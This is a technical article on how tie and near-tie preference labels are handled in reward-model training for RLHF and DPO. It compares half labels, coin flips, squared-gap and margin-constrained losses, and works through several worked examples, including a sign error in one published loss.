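# Tie and near-tie preference labels in reward-model training, and margin-constrained losses

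## Pairwise reward learning and where tie labels come from

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response, or a segment of a robot's behaviour, a single numerical score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to adjust a language model or a robot controller toward high-scoring outputs. The reward model learns to assign scores from comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

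Many of these comparisons have no clear winner. The annotator may call the two responses equal, which produces a tie label, or may name a winner that is only slightly better, which produces a near-tie. The standard training method doesn't accept tie labels, so developers must discard them, convert them into something else or change the method. Margin-constrained losses change the method by pushing the scores of a winner and a loser apart and limiting the score difference within a tied pair.

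### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that an item wins is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* makes that share depend only on the difference between the scores:

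$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Here Δ is the score gap, the first response's score minus the second's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to both scores leaves Δ unchanged, so we can't tell from a comparison whether both responses are good or both are bad.

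To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They run both responses through the network and adjust its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a strict pair, meaning a pair with a named winner, they put the winner first and minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr) = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

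Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4. If the annotator picked the answer with 1.2, the gap is 0.8, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The gradient with respect to the gap is −0.31, so a training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. If the annotator picked the other answer, the gap is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient grows in size to 0.69. The gradient never reaches zero. Its size is still about 0.05 at a correct gap of 3, so training keeps widening the gap for every strict pair, fast when the model has the order wrong and slowly when it has it right.

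This loss uses only which response the annotator preferred. At the same score gap, a pair labeled "slightly better" produces the same gradient on the scores as a pair labeled "much better". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe this in *ResponseRank* as recording the direction of a preference without its strength.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. Instead, it computes an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities. This reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). The difference between two such rewards replaces Δ in −log σ(Δ), so DPO has the same problems with ties as reward-model training.

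The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, a win for one response or a win for the other. Their probabilities always add up to one, σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1, so a tie has probability zero whatever the scores. When the scores are equal (Δ = 0), the model predicts that half of the annotators will pick one response and half will pick the other, which is wrong if every annotator calls the pair equal.

### Four meanings of one label

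A "same" label can stand for quite different judgements, and these have different consequences for the score gap.

Two responses may be labeled a tie because they are equally good. The clearest example is in *RENEW* (2026), a method for training world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will develop. An automatic judge compares two predicted sequences with the true one and records no preference when their errors are identical. Ties in language data are less exact. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba report on medical question answering, experts compared the factual correctness of two answers and often found no significant difference. These answers tie only on correctness, and one could still be much clearer than the other. A score gap of zero is the right target for a tied pair, provided that the reward model is meant to score the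 quality on which the responses tied.

A difference may also exist and be too small to notice. Rao and Kupper built a statistical model on this idea in 1967. In the account that Chen and colleagues give, a judge has a threshold of perception and declares a tie whenever the observed difference falls below it. B-Pref, a benchmark for learning robot control from preferences, has a simulated teacher that works in much the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, used a version that compares the true rewards of two behaviour segments and returns a tie when they differ by less than

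$$\delta_{\text{equal}} = 0.1 \times \frac{\text{average return} \times \text{segment length}}{\text{episode length}}$$

This teacher labels two segments a tie when their true returns differ by less than a tenth of the agent's average return over a segment of that length, so tied segments may still have different returns.

Ties are harder to interpret when the two answers have offsetting strengths. One medical answer may name the right drug in a confusing paragraph, while the other is well organised but leaves out a contraindication. Xu and colleagues note that a clinical question often has several reasonable formulations and treatment pathways, which makes it hard to rank answers consistently. An annotator who calls such a pair equal has weighed the qualities against each other, so the zero gap between the answers depends on that annotator's weights, and someone with different weights would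 have named a winner.

Annotators may also label a pair as a tie because they cannot judge it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that annotators for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset skipped some tasks that they could not rate effectively. Annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. Without these options, an annotator who cannot judge a pair will probably press "same". That label carries no information about the score gap, so a loss that uses it to pull the two scores together would treat the annotator's inability to judge as evidence that the responses are equally good.

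In public chatbot comparisons, a tie, or draw, is weak evidence that two models are equally able. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign of equal ability. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three datasets and found almost no connection between draws and how close the models' ratings were. Draws were more frequent on the easiest queries (a risk ratio of 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35), according to difficulty and subjectivity labels that GPT-4.1 assigned to 3,000 battles. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved prediction of later outcomes, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system.

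This result is about rating whole models, so it isn't evidence against using tie labels in reward modelling. Two correct answers to an easy question should get equal scores even if one came from a far stronger model. The result does suggest that ties are more common on some kinds of prompt. If so, a developer who removes ties also changes the mix of prompts in the training set.

### How common ties are

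No single tie rate exists. The share depends on what the annotator compares, where the threshold lies and who does the labelling.

| Pairs | Labeller | What counts as a tie | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (Xu and colleagues) | Experts | No significant difference in correctness | Up to 50% |
| Chatbot battles (Tang and colleagues) | Users | The user declares a draw | Roughly 30–40% |
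| General chat responses (Wang and colleagues) | 3–5 annotators with no tie option | The average preference rounds to zero | 22% |
| *Point_mass_easy*, simulated control (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated teacher | True rewards differ by less than the threshold | Over 95% |
| *Hopper_hop*, simulated control (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated teacher | Same rule | Over 73% or over 95%, depending on the learning method |
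| The two control tasks with the fewest ties (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated teacher | Same rule | 10.96% and 4.65% |

The control tasks have the most extreme figures in both directions. In *Point_mass_easy*, an agent has to steer a ball into a target area. The learning methods receive 400 labels in total, and fewer than 5% of them are strict, so fewer than 20 comparisons have a winner. This is likely because an agent that has not yet learned the task fails in many different ways that earn the same reward. Liu and colleagues give the example of two agents that end up in different places outside the target and both earn a true reward of zero.

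The share of tie and near-tie labels may depend as much on the human annotators as on the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's follow-up dataset of 40,476 comparisons, shows labels clustering near "better" on either side in the general, science and coding parts, but around zero in the multilingual part. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, and the researchers suspect that the vendor for the other parts had trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the vendor effect is unconfirmed.

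AI annotators seem to report very few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged arena comparisons and labelled only 4.25% of single-turn queries as ties, a category that included pairs in which both responses were poor. It reversed the human choice of winner in 1,102 cases, compared with 817 for a method that scores answers by the facts they contain. The paper attributes the higher count to how rarely GPT-4.1 called ties. A low tie rate in AI-labelled data is therefore weak evidence that the paired responses differ in quality.

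### Discarding ties and forcing a choice

Developers have mostly dealt with ties by removing them. Examples include Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, both described in 2024 reports that Chen and colleagues cite. The Llama 3 team trained with DPO on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred, so close pairs were rare.

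The alternative is to give annotators no way to declare a tie. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has "tie" in the middle, with the eight-point scale Anthropic used in its early RLHF work, which forces a decision because it has an even number of options. Wang and colleagues chose a forced choice for HelpSteer2-Preference to keep annotators from avoiding a decision and to make them examine small differences more closely.

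Their data provide some support for that reasoning. The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the ratings had missed a usable preference in nearly half of the apparent ties.

The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. If two annotators say that the first response is slightly better and a third says the same of the second, the average rounds to zero. The researchers excluded these zero pairs, 22% of the samples, as low-confidence labels that might add noise. They also removed 10% of tasks because even the three closest judgements differed too much. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after they removed outliers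 and wide disagreements, and to 0.878 after they removed the zero pairs.

HelpSteer3-Preference kept this procedure in 2025, except that Wang and colleagues published the zero pairs, which is useful to researchers. They still left these pairs out of reward-model training. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, names these two datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data, so their treatment of ties carries over to open reward models. He also calls the collection of such data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and published work may be a poor guide to what the large companies do.

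Other work from 2026 is split on whether to train on ties. *RENEW* excludes them by default. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids them where it can by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with the lowest-rated. Its improvement was smallest on HelpSteer2, which almost always has only two responses per prompt and so offers no choice of a more distant pair. The paper speculates that the weaker contrast was the cause. Xu and colleagues keep the ties in their medical data and add a loss term for them, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for fast video generation, trains its reward model with the tie as a separate outcome.

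Discarding ties wastes labels, which matters most when labels are expensive. If half of a set of expert medical comparisons are ties, discarding them doubles the cost of each usable label. It also leaves the reward model without examples of two responses that should score alike. The Bradley–Terry loss only widens gaps between scores, and according to *Reward Lightning*, the resulting models often give tied pairs sizeable gaps. Discarding ties also loses some information about strict preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly preferred to B, then B should beat C, even though nobody compared them. A tie between A and B supports the same inference.

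The effect of ignoring ties varies a great deal in practice. On *Point_mass_easy*, four earlier methods that, according to Liu and colleagues, largely ignored ties finished with average returns between 0.84 and 1.61, while an agent trained on the true reward reached about 897. The methods had little to learn from because there were almost no strict pairs. By contrast, *RENEW* reports that putting the excluded ties back with a target of one half changed prediction error only slightly and in no consistent direction, over five runs in each of three environments.

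When annotators with no preference are forced to choose, the recorded winner is close to a coin flip, but the loss treats it as a real win and pushes the scores apart in a random direction. These flips also pull the observed win rate toward one half, which biases the size of the learned gaps. Irrelevant cues, such as the order of the responses, may decide the close calls. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators leaned toward the second response, most markedly at the "slightly better" level, where they favoured the second in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so position may not fully explain the lean. If the interface has no tie button, nobody can recover the ties later. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the absence of human-labelled preference data with ties among its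 limitations.

Chen and colleagues in effect compared the two default ways of handling ties in DPO, which are to discard them or to treat them as strict preferences. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the marginally higher one counted as the winner. For summarisation, they used a DPO-trained model to select the closest pairs. Training on the clear pairs alone gave the best system in every task, and adding the tied pairs as strict preferences made results worse at nearly every setting. These ties came from automatic scores, so they may differ from the ones human annotators report, but discarding a tie looks safer than inventing a winner for it.

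## Tie labels in the standard loss: half labels, coin flips and squared differences

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, but developers can still train on tied pairs without replacing it. They can set a target of one half, pick a winner at random, enter the pair twice with opposite winners, or penalise the squared score gap. The first three methods use the same loss with different amounts of noise. The squared penalty is a different loss, and it pushes wide gaps toward zero much more strongly.

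### Half labels

The loss for strict pairs is a special case of cross-entropy, which compares the model's predicted probability with a target *y*, the probability that the first item wins:

$$L = -y\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-y)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - y$$

A win for the first item sets *y* = 1, which gives back −log σ(Δ). A half label sets *y* = ½:

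$$L_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{half}}}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$$

This gradient is zero only when the two scores are equal. Otherwise a training step lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. If the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4 and the annotator calls them equal, the gradient with respect to the gap is 0.19, so training narrows the gap. The loss is 0.77, slightly above the minimum for a tied pair, which is log 2, or about 0.69. Because of this minimum, the average loss on a dataset with many ties will look high even when the model fits well.

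When the reward gap Δ is small, the loss is close to log 2 + Δ²/8, so the size of its gradient grows in proportion to the gap. When the gap is large, the loss is close to |Δ|/2, and the size of the gradient levels off at ½.

Half labels go back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors could pick a clip, call the clips equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers gave equally good clips a target of one half each and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Some experiments replaced the contractors with a program that labeled pairs using the true reward. In Atari games with sparse rewards, many of these labels were ties because neither clip had earned any reward. The researchers comment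 in a footnote that ties still inform the reward model as long as they are not too common.

They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from σ(Δ) to 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). The loss for a half label is still lowest at a gap of zero, but the label has less effect on wide gaps. The gradient at Δ = 2 falls from 0.38 to 0.24, and at Δ = 10 it is close to zero because the predicted probability barely changes with the scores.

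Some experimental evidence suggests that half labels can help. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. One teacher always chose the segment with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Another gave a half label when the rewards were close, and another skipped pairs in which both segments scored poorly. On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, the half-label teacher and the skipping teacher both produced better agents than the teacher that always chose the correct winner. The skipping teacher gave no tie labels, so the half-label teacher's improvement may come as much from removing unhelpful strict labels as from the half labels themselves.

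Lee and colleagues also varied how the learner chose its 2,000 queries on Quadruped. Choosing the pairs that the reward model was least sure about produced more half labels than other sampling schemes, but the agents still reached higher returns. The chosen pairs also differed in other ways, so this shows only that a larger share of half labels did not prevent the higher returns.

### Coin flips and two-way labels

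A developer whose training code requires a winner for every pair can toss a coin for each tie. The gradient is σ(Δ) − 1 if the first response wins the toss and σ(Δ) if the second wins. The average is σ(Δ) − ½, the same as the half-label gradient. But each toss gives a gradient ½ above or below that average, so the gradient noise has a standard deviation of ½ at every value of Δ.

Coin flips add a lot of noise when the scores are already close. At Δ = 0, a half label doesn't change the scores, while a coin flip always pushes them apart. At Δ = 0.5, the average pull toward equal scores is only 0.12. Averaging over *n* independent tosses reduces the noise to ½/√*n*, so about 17 tied pairs with that gap are needed to make the noise as small as the pull.

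The developer can toss the coin again on every pass through the data, which gives each pair both winners over time. If the developer tosses it only once, at the start, each pair keeps the same winner on every pass, and a large network can memorise that winner. The reward gap on that pair then keeps growing, and the coin flip matches the half label only on average across many similar pairs.

Entering the pair in both orders avoids the chance element. One copy names the first response as the winner and the other names the second, and their losses add up to

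$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = 2L_{\text{half}}, \qquad \text{with gradient } 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

A tie can be entered as two copies, one with each response as the winner. If each copy has a weight of ½ and both are in the same training batch, the result is identical to a half label. If the copies fall in different batches, each step is as noisy as it would be with a coin-flip label, although every full pass through the data includes both copies. Developers who forget to halve the weights count each tie twice.

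*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the half label to the coin flip. It compares binary labels with labels that can take intermediate values, under a shared assumption about both kinds of feedback, and proves that the finer labels lead to lower Rademacher complexity for any family of reward models. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the error on new data. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, but the result fits the calculation above, in which a half label removes noise and keeps the average gradient.

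A pair can also receive labels in both directions by accident. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had vision-language models judge which of two images showed a robot closer to its goal, testing them on every ordered pair of 100 images per task. One model, Ovis2, preferred the second image in at least 80% of its labels on all four of its tasks, so many pairs must have received opposite winners when the order changed. Müller and Kudenko explain that, under cross-entropy, flipped labels on similar pairs pull the learned values toward zero. Ovis2 gave at most 98 "no preference" labels in 10,000. Training ignored these but included many pairs that the flipped labels had, in effect, turned into ties.

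They considered the shrinkage harmless in their setting because they used the scores only to guide exploration and the robot also received a true reward for reaching the goal. That reasoning doesn't apply when a reward model is the agent's only source of reward. If swapping the images reverses a judge's preference, the resulting ties may hide real differences in quality.

Müller and Kudenko also tried a loss based on the absolute error between the predicted probability and the label, which performed about as well. Under that loss, opposite labels on the same pair give errors of 1 − σ(Δ) and σ(Δ). These add up to 1 whatever the gap, so their gradients cancel and the two labels together have no effect on training. Two-way labels therefore match half labels under cross-entropy but not under every loss.

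### Squared score gaps

A developer can instead leave the strict pairs in cross-entropy and add a separate loss for ties:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \Delta^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial \Delta} = 2\Delta$$

The minimum is zero, at equal scores. Here are the gradients for one tied pair:

| Treatment of the tie | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half label | 0 | 0.122 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
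| Coin flip, first response wins | −0.500 | −0.378 | −0.119 | −0.00005 |
| Coin flip, second response wins | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Both orders, full weight on each | 0 | 0.245 | 0.762 | 1.000 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Squared gap with a weight of 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |

A positive gradient means that training narrows the gap. The half label's gradient is only slightly larger at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 2, while the squared gap's gradient is five times as large. No strict pair can produce a gradient larger than 1, so with the squared gap, one tied pair with a gap of 10 can outweigh 20 strict pairs. This matters most when scores are far apart early in training. An absolute-gap loss, |Δ|, avoids this growth because its gradient has the same size at every non-zero gap.

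The squared gap also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples this term, so a weight that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another. With a weight of ⅛, the squared gap pulls the two scores together about as strongly as the half label does when the gap is near zero. With a weight of 0.05, it pulls less strongly than the half label until the gap reaches about 5, and more strongly beyond that.

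### The constant-score solution and the weight on ties

Tie labels alone cannot train a reward model. A network that gives every response the same score has a gap of zero on every pair, so it minimises all of these losses (on average, in the case of coin flips) without distinguishing good responses from bad ones. Reversing the sign of every score also leaves the half-label and squared-gap losses unchanged, so ties can show which responses belong at the same level but not which level is better.

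When the model gives every response the same score, each strict pair has a gradient of −½, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Even a few strict pairs therefore move the model away from the constant solution. How far they move it depends on the number and weight of the ties.

Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses. A share *p* call them equal, and the rest all choose the first. If each half label has weight λ and each strict label has weight 1, the gradients balance when

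$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{(1-p) + \tfrac12\lambda p}{(1-p) + \lambda p}$$

With half of the labels tied and λ = 1, the predicted win probability is 0.75 and the gap is 1.10. With 95% tied, the probability falls to 0.525 and the gap to 0.10. Reducing λ to 0.05 raises the gap to 1.13. Separate pairs affect each other less directly, through shared parameters, but ties still push the gaps toward zero, which explains why very common ties can be a problem.

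A uniform reduction in scores may not matter much, since developers can rescale the rewards before training the agent, as Christiano and colleagues did by normalising theirs to a constant spread. But rescaling cannot help if the ties have made real differences smaller than the errors in the network's scores.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) instead increased the weight on ties by multiplying the half-label loss by 10. The goal was to teach a robot when a feature of its behaviour matters, such as its distance from a stove. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects that feature. If the stove is off in both, the states are equivalent at any distance. Ties are valuable here because they show when the feature should have no effect.

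In the notation used above, their loss over *N* pairs is

$$L = \frac1N\left(\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}} L_{\text{half}} + \sum_{\text{strict pairs}} L\right), \qquad \lambda = 10$$

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report up to 15% better reward accuracy than a multi-task baseline when the robot had only 5 to 10 preference queries for a new task. Their baselines used the same tie weight of 10 when learning representations, so the improvement isn't evidence for that weight.

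They also tested excluding tied pairs, which helped only when the robot combined already learned features into a linear reward. In that setting they replaced each tie with a new query that had a winner. This takes no human time with a simulated user, but a human annotator would have spent time on every skipped pair. Even with heavily weighted ties, the robot didn't fully learn when to ignore a feature. Some learned features still varied when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Increasing the weight on existing ties cannot make up for missing ones, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute the problem to random sampling, which can miss important regions of a continuous space.

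### Multi-Type Preference Learning

The most extensive test of the squared-gap loss is Multi-Type Preference Learning (MTPL), a robot-control method from Liu and colleagues. It keeps cross-entropy for strict pairs and adds the mean squared score gap over tied pairs:

$$L_{\text{MTPL}} = L_{\text{strict}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ties}}\left[(r_1-r_2)^2\right]$$

Liu and colleagues added the tie term to four existing methods. PEBBLE pre-trains an agent to explore and relabels its past experience whenever the reward model changes. RUNE uses uncertainty in the learned rewards to guide exploration, MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform, and SeqRank infers further comparisons from the transitivity of preferences. The researchers ran each method with and without the tie term on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics simulations,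 using five random seeds. Each task allowed from 200 to 1,000 labels. The tie weight α was 0.05 in 34 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and 0.01 to 0.04 in the other six.

All labels came from B-Pref's simulated teacher, whose tie threshold rises with the agent's average return. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, an average return of 1 gives a threshold of 0.005, and a return of 900 gives 4.5. In *Point_mass_easy*, the original methods' average return never rose far above 1, so nearly all their ties must have been pairs in which neither segment earned a meaningful reward.

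The tie term raised the average return in all 40 combinations. The largest relative gains came on the two tasks with very few strict labels, shown here as means and standard deviations over the five seeds:

| Method | *Point_mass_easy*, original | *Point_mass_easy*, with tie term | *Hopper_hop*, original | *Hopper_hop*, with tie term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 1.25 ± 1.14 | 677 ± 290 | 0.17 ± 0.34 | 20.3 ± 40.5 |
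| RUNE | 1.14 ± 0.78 | 165 ± 289 | 2.99 ± 5.41 | 15.5 ± 30.3 |
| MRN | 1.61 ± 1.92 | 718 ± 184 | 3.86 ± 5.25 | 20.4 ± 40.7 |
| SeqRank | 0.84 ± 0.87 | 414 ± 301 | 27.8 ± 54.9 | 43.4 ± 52.2 |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 40,490% on *Point_mass_easy*. The percentage is so large because the original returns were close to 1. The return of 897 that an agent reached with the true reward is a more informative baseline. The tie term raised the four methods from almost nothing to between 18% and 80% of that return.

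This improvement probably arises because, with fewer than 20 strict labels, the reward model can easily give different scores to equally unsuccessful behaviours, and the agent then pursues these meaningless differences. The tie term brings the scores of failures closer together, so the differences learned from the few strict labels stand out.

The *Hopper_hop* result is much weaker. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 3,188%, but PEBBLE's mean return with ties was only 20 (standard deviation 40), against 254 for an agent with the true reward. Five runs would give that mean and standard deviation if one reached about 100 and the other four stayed near zero. The MRN result has the same pattern.

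The headline average gain of 27.34% excludes these two tasks and covers the other eight across all four methods. The gains are uneven. Their median is about 17%, and one of the 32, RUNE's rise from 306 to 835, adds about five points to the average. On the task with the fewest ties (4.65% of labels), the gains were between 2% and 4%.

Few of these gains are convincing individually. On the task with 10.96% ties, PEBBLE went from 454 ± 260 to 559 ± 252. With five seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 160, which is larger than the difference. The case for MTPL depends on the consistent direction of the results across methods and tasks. If the researchers chose the six smaller tie weights by looking at final returns, that consistency would partly result from the tuning.

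The learned rewards also improved in most cases. With the tie term, their correlation with the true reward was lower in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The percentage gain in return tended to be larger on tasks with more ties, although low starting returns inflate the percentages on some of those tasks.

Liu and colleagues varied the tie weight α for MRN on *Walker_walk* and *Pendulum_swingup*. Training on both ties and strict pairs worked best, and performance declined slightly when α reached 1. Training on ties alone helped, though less than training on strict pairs alone. This is surprising because a tie loss is the same for a reward and its negation. Any benefit probably came from the agent's exploration or from the reward network's random starting scores.

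It is also unclear how much of MTPL's advantage comes from the squared gap rather than from using ties. Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods largely ignored ties, but Lee and colleagues had already trained PEBBLE on half labels in B-Pref. If the baselines ignored ties, the experiment compares using ties with discarding them. If the baselines pooled half labels with strict labels, ties would have outnumbered strict labels by at least 19 to 1 on *Point_mass_easy*, and each label would have had equal weight. MTPL averages the tie loss separately and multiplies it by 0.05, so its advantage could then come mainly from giving ties less weight. Training the baselines on half labels with a tuned weight would separate these explanations.

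A simulated teacher produced all the MTPL labels by applying one threshold to one known reward, so its ties never reflect offsetting strengths or an inability to judge. Liu and colleagues expect the method to help with fine-tuning language models, where human annotators often call ties for those reasons, but they tested it only on simulated control tasks.

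## Margin-constrained losses that hold tied scores together

In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu and colleagues trained on ties from human experts, which Liu and colleagues' simulated tests left out. Xu's team kept the Bradley–Terry loss on strict pairs and added a term meant to hold the two scores of a tied pair together. They call the result a margin-constrained loss. However, the tie term has the wrong sign in the published formula, so a developer who copied it would push tied scores apart.

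### The Quark loss and its sign

The formula belongs to a reward model that scores the factual correctness of medical answers. In the notation used above, its objective is

$$J = L_{\text{strict}} + \lambda L_{\text{same}}, \qquad L_{\text{same}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{ties}}\bigl[\log \sigma(|\Delta|)\bigr]$$

where λ is the weight on ties. Xu and colleagues return to the idea for another reward model, which scores helpfulness. There they give no formula, only the aim that |Δ| → 0 for every "same" pair. They argue that discarding ties leaves mostly easy comparisons and weakens the model near the decision boundary, where the score gap is close to zero and the predicted winner can change.

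The printed term has the opposite effect. Its value is 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.474 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.127 at a gap of 2, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. Its gradient with respect to |Δ| is −σ(−|Δ|), which is negative at every gap, so with a positive λ each training step moves the tied scores further apart. The gradient's magnitude is largest, near ½, when the scores are almost equal.

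Since |Δ| is the higher score minus the lower one, −log σ(|Δ|) is the strict-pair loss with the currently higher-scoring response labelled the winner. This is a form of pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions. If the reward model scores two tied answers at 1.2 and 0.4, the printed term gives a gradient of −0.31, the same as if an expert had voted for the first answer.

A later version of the report still prints the formula this way. This is most likely a mistake in the write-up, because the stated aim is clear and a single missing minus sign would produce the error. But the main text gives no value for λ, and a negative λ would also reverse the effect, so we can't tell from the formula alone what the team ran.

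### Two possible repairs

Two small changes would make the term do what Xu and colleagues describe. Neither comes from their report.

One is to put a minus sign inside the logistic function, which gives −log σ(−|Δ|). This enters the lower-scoring response as the winner, so training always narrows the gap. The result is closely related to the half-label loss. Because log σ(|Δ|) = |Δ| + log σ(−|Δ|),

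$$L_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(|\Delta|) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-|\Delta|) = -\log\sigma(-|\Delta|) - \tfrac12|\Delta|$$

and therefore

$$-\log\sigma(-|\Delta|) = L_{\text{half}} + \tfrac12|\Delta|, \qquad -\log\sigma(|\Delta|) = L_{\text{half}} - \tfrac12|\Delta|$$

So the repaired term is a half label plus a constant pull of ½ toward equal scores. The printed term subtracts that pull instead of adding it. Since a half label never pulls harder than ½, the printed term always widens the gap between the scores.

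The constant pull matters most when the score gap Δ is near zero. A half label's pull fades as the scores approach each other, but the repaired term still has a pull of about ½ at the smallest non-zero gap. Its gradient jumps from −½ to ½ as Δ passes through zero, so the loss has a kink there. With a fixed step size, the two scores will keep overshooting each other instead of settling, although lowering the learning rate during training makes the overshoot smaller.

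The other repair keeps the printed term but gives it a negative weight. The pull toward equality is then σ(−|Δ|), which also starts at ½ but falls as the gap grows, so this version closes small gaps and has little effect on large ones. That would be useful if a large gap usually meant that the tie label was wrong, but when the label is right, the term barely corrects the model's largest errors.

The average of the two repaired losses is exactly |Δ|/2, or half the absolute-gap loss. The table gives the gradients with respect to the size of the gap, and a positive value means that training narrows it:

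| Loss on a tied pair | Just above 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed term, weight 1 | −0.500 | −0.378 | −0.119 | −0.00005 |
| Minus sign inside σ | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Printed term, weight −1 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.00005 |
| Half label | 0 | 0.122 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| Absolute gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How λ moves the scores

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a medical question at A = 1, B = 0 and C = 2. The experts preferred A to B and called B and C equal. Nobody compared A with C, but the two labels together suggest that A is better than C, and the model wrongly scores C higher.

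Treat the three scores as numbers that training can move freely, and take one gradient step of size 1. The strict pair raises A and lowers B by σ(−1) = 0.27. The tie term moves B and C by λ times its gradient at a gap of 2:

| Tie term | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| None | 0 | 1.27 | −0.27 | 2.00 |
| Minus sign inside σ | 0.2 | 1.27 | −0.09 | 1.82 |
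| Minus sign inside σ | 1 | 1.27 | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Minus sign inside σ | 3 | 1.27 | 2.37 | −0.64 |
| Printed term | 1 | 1.27 | −0.39 | 2.12 |
| Printed term | −1 | 1.27 | −0.15 | 1.88 |

A moves by the same amount in every case because it appears only in the strict pair. Without a tie term, C doesn't move, and the model still ranks it first. With the minus sign inside σ and λ = 1, A overtakes C in a single step. But the tie term raises B by more than the strict pair lowers it, so A's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.66. At λ = 3, the step overshoots and puts B above A, contradicting the experts' one clear preference.

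With λ = 1, the printed term raises C further and lowers B further. With a weight of −1, it pulls B and C toward each other, but too weakly to stop the gap between them from growing slightly, from 2 to 2.03, because the strict pair lowers B faster than the tie lowers C.

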